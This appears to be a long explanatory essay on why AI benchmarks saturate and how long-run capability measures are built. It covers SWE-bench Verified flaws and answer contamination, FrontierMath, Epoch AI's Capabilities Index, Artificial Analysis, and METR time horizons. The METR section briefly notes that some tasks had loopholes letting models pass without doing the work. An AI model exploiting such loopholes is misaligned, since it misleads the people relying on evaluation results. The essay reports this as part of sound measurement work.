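SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem that users reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. It succeeds if the project's own tests, which it cannot see, then pass.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, it abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

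Its staff had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Many of the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One accepted only solutions with a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description did not give. Other tests checked for fixes that the model had not been asked to make.

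That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the other tasks would score about 84%, so the leaders were already within about 3 points of the practical ceiling. The true number of faults may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of only 5–10%. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the label comes from a public review of benchmark quality that Epoch AI launched in October 2026.

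OpenAI also found that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled the software's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to fifteen turns each. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini did so when given little more than a task's identification number.

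These tests prove exposure but don't measure how much it raised models' scores. The 31 suspicious tasks account for 6 percentage points, as much as the top score had risen in the previous six months, but nobody knows how many of them GPT-5.2 would have solved anyway. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers.

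### FrontierMath Tier 4: from 5% to 98% in fourteen months

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians. The first three tiers of difficulty appeared in November 2024, and no model solved even 2% of the problems. Epoch AI added a fourth tier on 11 July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem with an answer that a computer can check, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The best model at launch solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems.

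| Model | Version of the test | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected, June 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected, June 2026 | 97.6% |

Two of the 43 problems in the corrected test are public and do not count, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

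The test changed in the middle of this series. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If no model could earn credit on those 19 problems, the highest possible score on the original test was 62%. Rescaling the scores to account for this raises the 5% of July 2025 to 8%, which hardly affects the overall rise. But it also raises GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to 61%, so about half of the jump to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% may come from the repair.

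OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, so an obvious suspicion is that leaked answers raised its models' scores. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of those that OpenAI could see. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, though the samples are too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Epoch AI's earlier *FrontierMath Tier 4* found that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were withheld ones.

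Most of the rise therefore came from models getting better at mathematics. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Models were also proving new results outside any benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom mention in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry.

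### Why designers don't write a test that lasts ten years

Making benchmarks much harder would delay saturation but leave them uninformative for years, because a logistic curve is flat at the bottom as well as the top. Suppose a test has a discrimination of 0.15, the frontier advances 14 points a year, and the difficulty is set so that the best model reaches 90% after ten years. Every model would score below 1% for nearly seven of those years, so nobody could use the test to compare them. Designers therefore aim just above the current frontier, which makes a benchmark informative at once but worn out soon after.

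A benchmark could instead have a much wider range of questions. With a discrimination of 0.03, the same frontier would take about ten years to go from 10% to 90%, and the best score would rise by around 10 percentage points a year in the middle of the range. But the designers would have to write questions today for models eight or nine years away, know the answers, and guess how hard AI will find the questions. Experts have been bad at guessing this difficulty. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems in the original FrontierMath might resist AI for several years, and Epoch AI wrote that some Tier 4 problems might go unsolved for decades.

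Scores on other tests designed to challenge the most capable models reached or nearly reached the maximum at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

### Chess engines and speech recognition

Some measures of computer ability have lasted for decades. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published ratings of chess programs since 1984. They use the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match:

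expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

Chess ratings use the same logistic curve, with the opponent's rating in place of a test's difficulty. As programs improve, so do their opponents, and the test gets harder without anyone writing new questions. Old programs still run, so testers can play them against new ones to put both on the same scale, much as climate scientists run two instruments side by side. The rules of chess also make the result of each game clear.

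The Elo system works less well once both players are nearly perfect, because almost every game is a draw. Suppose the stronger engine wins 4% of the games, loses 1% and draws the rest. Its score is 51.5%, a lead of only 10 Elo points. Without the draws, it would score 80%, a lead of 241 points. Testers now often start engine games from lopsided positions and let each engine play both sides. This produces more decisive games, but a rating point from these games doesn't mean the same thing as one from ordinary chess.

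Speech recognition has an equally durable unit, the word error rate. It is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words actually spoken. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations from the early 1990s, the error rate was above 40% in the mid-1990s. Microsoft's system reached 5.9% in 2016, which the company found to be level with professional transcribers.

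This measure lasted mainly because progress was slow. On the logistic scale, cutting errors from 43% to 5.9% in 21 years is a gain of about 0.12 units a year. At that rate, a benchmark score takes 37 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The language models in the earlier example gain 2.1 units a year. Switchboard eventually reached much the same ceiling as MMLU. Careful transcribers disagree about mumbled words and half-finished sentences, and IBM put their error rate at 5.1% in 2017. Below about 5%, a lower error rate may only show that a system agrees with one particular transcript.

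Both measures stayed meaningful because each covered a single task. A chess rating doesn't measure whether a program can write a letter, and a system can transcribe a conversation perfectly without understanding it. Language models do thousands of different things, and their developers keep adding more, so no single task could measure their overall capability for forty years.

### What developers use when the tests run out

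One way to keep a benchmark useful is to write new questions for every round, because new questions cannot have leaked into training data. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems ten new research problems in each batch, and expert reviewers grade the proofs. In the third batch, in October 2026, the best system solved nine, two more than in the second batch, according to First Proof (2026). But the two batches share no questions, so the second may have been harder, and with ten problems in each, a gain of two could easily be luck.

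Epoch AI has turned to problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and a computer checks every proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other systems solved none. Checking proofs by computer removes the need for an answer key, but for now nearly every model scores zero. Each problem also allows only one clean test, because a published solution can end up in the next model's training data.

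Safety decisions often depend on showing that a model cannot yet do something dangerous, and a test cannot show this once the model scores near the maximum. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out the tests Anthropic had used to rule out the next level of risk for earlier models. It also solved most of the long software tasks that METR uses. So Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. They said no, and the model stayed below the threshold for the next risk level.

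People who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers, so their opinion is evidence. But sixteen employees are a small panel, and they have a stake in the result because their company wants to release the model. The standard of an entry-level researcher also changes over time, because one who hands most of the coding to AI does a different job from one hired two years earlier.

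## Can composite indices join short-lived benchmarks into one long series?

A composite index gives each AI model one number based on its results on many benchmarks. New benchmarks usually appear before the old ones stop distinguishing between models, so an index could in principle run for decades, much as the temperature record has outlasted the thermometers that contributed to it. This depends on how the index combines the scores. An average is no longer comparable with its earlier values once its publisher replaces a test. Epoch AI's index instead estimates how hard each test is, using results from models that were run on several tests.

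### Why averages have to start again

The company Artificial Analysis publishes an index that averages test scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

Suppose such an index has two tests, and a model scores 90% on one and 50% on the other. Its average is 70%. The publisher then replaces the easier test with a new one on which the same model scores 20%. The average drops to 35%, although the model hasn't changed.

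Artificial Analysis has repeatedly changed how its Intelligence Index is calculated. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the best models scored 50 or less on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1, which upgraded three tests, dropped one and changed the weights. An August update introduced new AI models to grade the answers, and scores rose slightly. Claude Opus 5 then led the index with 63. Anyone who plotted these scores as one series would conclude that the best AI had become worse since the top score was 73. By November the index had reached version 5.0. An online gallery of models, *AA Intelligence Index*, lists any model without a version 5.0 score as "N/A", even if it had a score under the previous version.

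AA-Briefcase, the part of the index made up of simulated office projects, is scored differently from the rest. AI judges compare pairs of submissions, and the results help determine each model's rating, which is similar to a chess rating. Artificial Analysis freezes this rating when it adds a model, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. Freezing keeps old scores steady, but it also means later comparisons can't correct a rating. The score also reaches its maximum at a rating of 2,500, though neither limit matters much to a customer choosing a model this month.

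### Comparing models that share no test

To join two tests without a break, it helps to have a model that took both. Suppose three models have these scores:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested |
| Model 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model 3 | not tested | 50% |

If the discrimination α is 1 on both tests, a model that scores 50% on the logistic curve has a capability equal to the test's difficulty. A score of 88% puts a model two units above that level, and 12% puts it two units below. Model 2 is therefore two units above model 1 and two units below model 3, so model 3 is four units above model 1, even though they have no test in common.

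If α is 2 on test B, its scores climb twice as steeply. The same 12% then puts model 2 only one unit below test B, and the gap between models 1 and 3 shrinks to 3 units. In general, with these scores,

gap = 2/α(A) + 2/α(B)

The four scores in the table do not determine which gap is right. Three capabilities, two difficulties and two discriminations make seven unknowns. Choosing a zero point and a unit removes two, which leaves five unknowns and only four scores.

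Giving model 1 the harder test would barely help. It would score 1.8% if the gap is 4 and 0.2% if the gap is 3, which on 100 questions means about two right answers or none. Model 3 would score 98% or 95% on test A, and those scores are nearly as hard to tell apart. To measure how steep test B is, researchers need several models that score in the middle of its range and whose capabilities are known from other tests.

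### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this reasoning to 41 benchmarks at once. It uses the same logistic curve, with one capability value for each model and separate difficulty and discrimination values for each benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a discrimination of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has 0.21. A model at 140 points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML is therefore more useful for linking models that are far apart in capability, and ARC-AGI for separating models that are close.

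A computer estimates all these values together by searching for the combination whose predicted scores are closest to the real ones. In the original version, Epoch AI minimised the squared errors plus a penalty on large values, a technique called regularisation. Without regularisation, a model that scored 100% on every benchmark it took would have an infinite estimated capability, because the logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinity. But the penalty also shrinks estimates that rest on only a few scores.

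The scores alone cannot fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. The original version fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is one-twentieth of the gap between those two models. Makers of early thermometers used the freezing and boiling points of water in much the same way.

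In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best one. It allows for more random scatter in the middle of a benchmark's range than near the ends. If scores typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, for example, they scatter by 6 points around an expected 90%. The published figure for each AI model is the average of its plausible values, with an interval that contains 90% of them. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Because the calculation assumes a logistic curve, the intervals cover noise in the scores but not the possibility that the curve is wrong.

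Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates, companies or computing power, so the upward trend is a finding rather than an assumption.

### How well one number predicts many scores

The evidence for the method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and limited the main analysis to data from 2023 onwards.

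The fitted curves explain about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, since almost any method would predict high scores on easy tests. Predicting which models do well within a single benchmark is harder. The curves explain an average of 71% of the variation within benchmarks that have more than 25 scores, and 81% within those that have more than 40.

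The remaining prediction errors differ by model family. Several Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which tests locating photographs, while Gemini models tend to do the opposite. One number per model cannot show such specialisation, and whether a single general capability exists is a separate question.

Epoch AI also compared the index with METR's measurements of how long a software task each model can complete, which are not part of the index. It fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Index scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that the index is more informative than a typical single benchmark, though it is not fully independent of METR's measurements because it includes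 several coding benchmarks.

The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or roughly 13 points on the public scale. If the trend continues, the best models will reach about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. As a check, Epoch AI fitted the trend using only models released before September 2024 and compared the forecast with later models. The forecast was slightly too low. Epoch AI had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just before the first models trained to reason at length, so a small miss is a fairly good result, though it is only one forecast over one year.

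The scale also yields a central estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold each year, which is broadly consistent with earlier research. But estimates from different model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so almost any earlier estimate would have been consistent with that range.

The index's annual rise depends on the period covered, which is the most worrying result for a long-run record. When Epoch AI dropped benchmarks at random, in 100 different combinations, the rise hardly changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year. But when it added about 100 scores from before 2023, the rise fell by about a quarter, to 0.42. Few of the earlier models have enough scores to place them reliably, so for most purposes the series is less than four years long.

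### What happens to old scores when new data arrive

Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again, because everything is fitted jointly. It also says it may revisit the two anchor values.

In the paper's main analysis, for example, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. When Epoch AI added older models' scores from before 2023, these estimates changed to 1.62 and 2.61, and the gap between them shrank by about 6%.

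The larger revision from HadCRUT4 to HadCRUT5 came from better corrections to old readings and better estimates for places with no readings. Unlike a new thermometer reading in 2026, which does not change the estimated temperature for 1940, a new test result in 2026 can change a composite index's estimate of GPT-4's capability.

The unit of the index can change too. If new results showed that GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 5% smaller than Epoch AI had estimated, that lead would still be 20 points by definition, and every other distance would grow to compensate. A later model's 20-point lead over GPT-5 would become 21 points. Anyone can redo the calculation, because the scores are on record and the code is public. But once a company withdraws an anchor model, nobody can give it a new test, whereas a thermometer can still be checked against freezing water.

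Consumer price indices also have to continue when the goods in them are replaced, and statisticians manage this by chaining. For example, if a basket of goods that includes film cameras costs 100 in the first year and 104 in the second, statisticians might then switch to a basket that includes smartphones and costs 250 in the second year and 255 in the third. They multiply the two changes, 1.04 × 1.02 = 1.061, and report a rise of 6.1% over two years. This method requires prices for both baskets in the second year, just as joining two AI tests requires models that took both. Adding later baskets doesn't change the earlier links, so the published figures stay the same.

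Chained indices can drift, however. Suppose an index gives two goods equal weight, and one of them is half-price for a month. The average price ratio is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 when the sale starts and (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 when it ends. Multiplying these gives 1.125, so the index shows inflation of 12.5% although both prices are back where they started. Statisticians can avoid this with a different formula, such as the geometric mean. The ECI does not drift in this way because it is fitted to all the scores at once, but for the same reason new scores can change its past values.

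Price indices have a more basic advantage because each link in the chain is a ratio of two prices that shoppers could see. A link between two AI tests depends on the tests' discriminations, which nobody can observe.

### The assumed curve sets the spacing

Schools that follow pupils over many years have a problem closer to that of AI. A nine-year-old and a fourteen-year-old cannot usefully sit the same mathematics exam, so testers put some identical questions into the exams of neighbouring grades and link the grades in a chain. They have far more data than AI researchers, often hundreds of questions each answered by thousands of pupils. Even so, the results depend on the statistical method used to build the scale. The gap between strong and weak pupils can widen with age on one scale and narrow on another, and testers cannot tell from the pupils' answers which is right.

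Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. Critics object that this linearity comes from the choice of curve. On every benchmark, a logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%, and no one can confirm from the scores alone that the two gains are equal.

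Epoch AI's own tests support the objection. In one, Epoch AI replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On that line, the rise from 50% to 73% counts for more than three times as much as the rise from 88% to 95%. Yet the two versions fit about equally well. The logistic curve explains 86.4% of the variation, and the line explains 86.8%.

The choice of curve matters less than this example suggests, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of a harder one, where the two curves nearly agree. With plenty of tests at every level of difficulty, the choice would have little effect on the broad trend. It matters most at the frontier, where tests are scarcest and people most want to know how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI notes that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models tested on them scored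 near zero.

The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in position and steepness. Faulty questions break this assumption. Errors in MMLU limit a perfect model to about 93%, so the logistic curve would place that model 2.6 units above the test's difficulty (with α = 1), even if it were really 10 units above. On four-option multiple-choice tests, guessing earns 25%, so the curve places the weakest models too high.

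Users' impressions are little help in checking the spacing between models' scores. With the earlier data included, GPT-4 scores about 0.6 units above GPT-3 on the index and GPT-5 about 1.0 above GPT-4, but many users found the second jump less impressive. Epoch AI suggests that releases such as GPT-4o and o3 made GPT-5 less of a surprise, and that its estimates for early models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but either would also explain away almost any mismatch between the index and users' impressions.

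### Few models take both old and new tests

The Rosetta Stone study covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but Epoch AI had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth, or an average of about seven per model. The missing scores are not random, because companies stop running a test once their models have mastered it, and many old models were never tested on later benchmarks. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore requires a chain of comparisons through several models and tests in between, and each step adds some error.

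Small differences in the index are unreliable for this reason. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150.0 on its medium setting and 149.6 on its high setting. Yet the high setting did better on both OTIS Mock AIME (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%). It may have done worse on other tests, or been run on a different set.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rebuilds the index with even thinner data. It adds more benchmarks, human test-takers and a separate entry for each reasoning setting, which left the researchers with only 6% of the possible scores. The eight benchmarks most typical of older question-answering had no results from models newer than mid-2024. When the researchers tried to estimate four abilities per model instead of one, repeated runs of the calculation gave different answers. The runs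 agreed only after the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The second assumption is reasonable for comparing current models with people, but a record meant to show whether AI is improving should not use it, because it treats improvement as likely from the start.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which it used to assess Claude Mythos Preview. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* and *Epoch AI* describe it as an adaptation of Epoch AI's code that covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Private tests are less likely to leak into other companies' training data, and Anthropic can write hard ones whenever it needs them. But so few models have scores on both the private and the public tests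 that Anthropic's index scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though the methods are nearly the same and the data overlap.

Epoch AI has tried to reduce the problem by admitting only models with enough useful results. It first required four scores of any kind, but now requires at least four between 10% and 90%, the range where a benchmark separates models well. GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME would not count towards the four, although Epoch AI keeps all the scores of a model that qualifies. It also runs some tests itself and has added older benchmarks to lengthen the series.

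More overlap would be fairly easy to create. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, can run new tests on it years later, as chess testers do with old engines. Older models would score near zero on the hardest new benchmarks, so tests of medium difficulty would be the most useful to add.

### New tests follow the models

Benchmark designers set the difficulty just above the current frontier and favour the skills developers are working on. The mix of skills in the index therefore changes along with the models.

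Suppose that every year models gain 3 units of ability in coding and 1 unit in everything else. An index that is half coding rises by 2 units a year. If new benchmarks raise the share of coding to 80%, the index rises by 2.6 units a year. Progress appears to have sped up by 30%, though the models are improving as fast as before. Such a change may be one reason why the index has risen more steeply since 2024.

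Epoch AI replies that it looks for varied and economically valuable benchmarks, and that it infers their difficulty from results instead of setting it by hand. However, the mix of skills can still change. Epoch AI accepts that its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It also acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

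Epoch AI tested for a related problem, which is that developers may train models to do well on particular benchmarks. It compared nine recent benchmarks for which large AI companies had published results with ten for which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with published results, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that such training does little to inflate the index. The test does not rule out a gradual change in what the whole collection measures, since designers of both kinds of benchmark may favor the same skills.

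A different approach is to rate the difficulty of questions without looking at how models perform. ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, does this with 18 scales for different kinds of knowledge and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues, who developed it, described each level from 0 upwards. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study. An AI model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against people's.

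In ADeLe, a model's ability on a scale is roughly the difficulty level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Testing another model does not change this score, because raters set each question's difficulty using written descriptions. Adding harder questions need not change old scores either. This makes ADeLe closer to a thermometer than the ECI is, provided that future raters apply the descriptions in the same way.

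The spacing between levels is less well justified. On the Volume scale, each level above the lowest ones means ten times as much working time for a competent person, so equal steps have a clear meaning. On the knowledge scales, the levels follow the stages of education, and nothing shows that the step from high school to undergraduate knowledge is as large as the step from undergraduate to graduate. ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but none of its questions is rated above 5. On every scale at least one model has already passed that level, so the best models' scores are extrapolations until someone writes harder questions.

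## Can the length of tasks AI completes serve as the long-run measure?

Each level on ADeLe's Volume scale stands for a length of working time. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, bases its whole measure on working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of about 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has a horizon of about 110 minutes. Both figures are on the same scale, which has no maximum.

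That makes the horizon an obvious candidate for an AI counterpart to the Keeling curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, mention an essay that proposed METR's chart for this role. They add that METR's chart plots a statistical estimate that people can criticise and improve, whereas the Keeling curve plots a direct measurement of a physical quantity.

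### Timing people, then testing models

METR set out the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all from three sets:

- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 single steps that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds.
- HCAST contributed 97 software tasks that take between 1 minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench contributed 7 research problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours.

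One 3-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 9-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data between two formats, then write a program that does the conversion. A computer scores every task.

To measure how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which there was no usable time. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

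The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Epoch AI's index also uses this function, but it estimates a task's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures difficulty by timing people on the task.

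Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the expression in the outer brackets is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is 23%. To find the 80% horizon, we solve the formula for task length. σ(x) reaches 80% when x = ln 4 = 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 2 hours, which is about 24 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
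|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 32 hours | 8% |

The gap between 24 minutes and 2 hours is typical. In METR's data, 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, though both have doubled at almost the same rate.

METR fits β separately for each model, so the ranking can depend on the chosen probability. A second model with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and β = 1 ranks behind the first at 50% but ahead of it at 80%, where its horizon is 34 minutes. METR later found that a single β for all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than separate ones do, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. With a shared β, the order of the models is the same at every probability.

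The notes to METR's chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, address two common misreadings. A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among 2-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the original series, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

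### The original trend and its first revision

In the March 2025 data, the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Including models released later in 2025 shortens the doubling time to 196 days. The fit for each model doesn't use its release date, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

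In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the suite. The update added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. Many of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
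| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR changed its testing software at the same time, and it checked the effect by running five models on the old tasks with both systems, much as a weather service would check a new thermometer against the old one. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old system to 6.0 on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old system, probably because its instructions and tools suited them. When METR ran three models on the new tasks, each model's horizon was nearly identical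 on both systems.

Joining the old and new tasks was harder. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the original series, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the original values and drew one trend line through the old and new estimates together. The original GPT-3 value itself came from a close relative, which METR tested and assigned GPT-3's release date because GPT-3 was no longer available in 2025. Keeping the old value is reasonable for GPT-2, because its 2-second horizon depends mostly on the very short tasks, and the added tasks all came from HCAST, where the shortest task takes a minute. Keeping the earliest values unchanged also explains why the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed.

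The models that METR measured on both task suites show how much the choice of tasks matters. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's (4.7 doublings) on the original suite and 61 times as long (5.9 doublings) on version 1.1. The gap in doublings grew by about a quarter, a proportionally larger revision than the one from HadCRUT4 to HadCRUT5. Most of the new estimates are within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts a slight change in the quantity it estimates in exchange for a better suite.

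### Twelve hours, or somewhere between 5 and 66

METR acknowledged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated by the end of February 2026. Although a scale measured in hours has no upper limit, any set of tasks does, and version 1.1 contains no task longer than 30 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

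A rough calculation shows why so few tasks give such a wide interval. Suppose the estimate depended only on those 19 tasks and the model's true success rate on them was 50%. The model could still have scored 72% because of which tasks METR happened to include. With β = 0.6, a 72% success rate corresponds to a horizon three times as long as a 50% success rate does.

For models near the top of the suite's range, small choices in the analysis also matter. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five that remained from RE-Bench. Excluding them changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high RE-Bench scores legitimate because the model is especially good at that kind of optimisation problem.

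A model's 50% horizon can fall when the model gets better at easy tasks. METR took Opus 4.6's data and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing them made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. The problem lies in the assumed shape of the curve, and when METR tried a range of other curves, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

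Until March 2026, METR's calculation also mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the error had distorted the trend as well as the most recent estimates.

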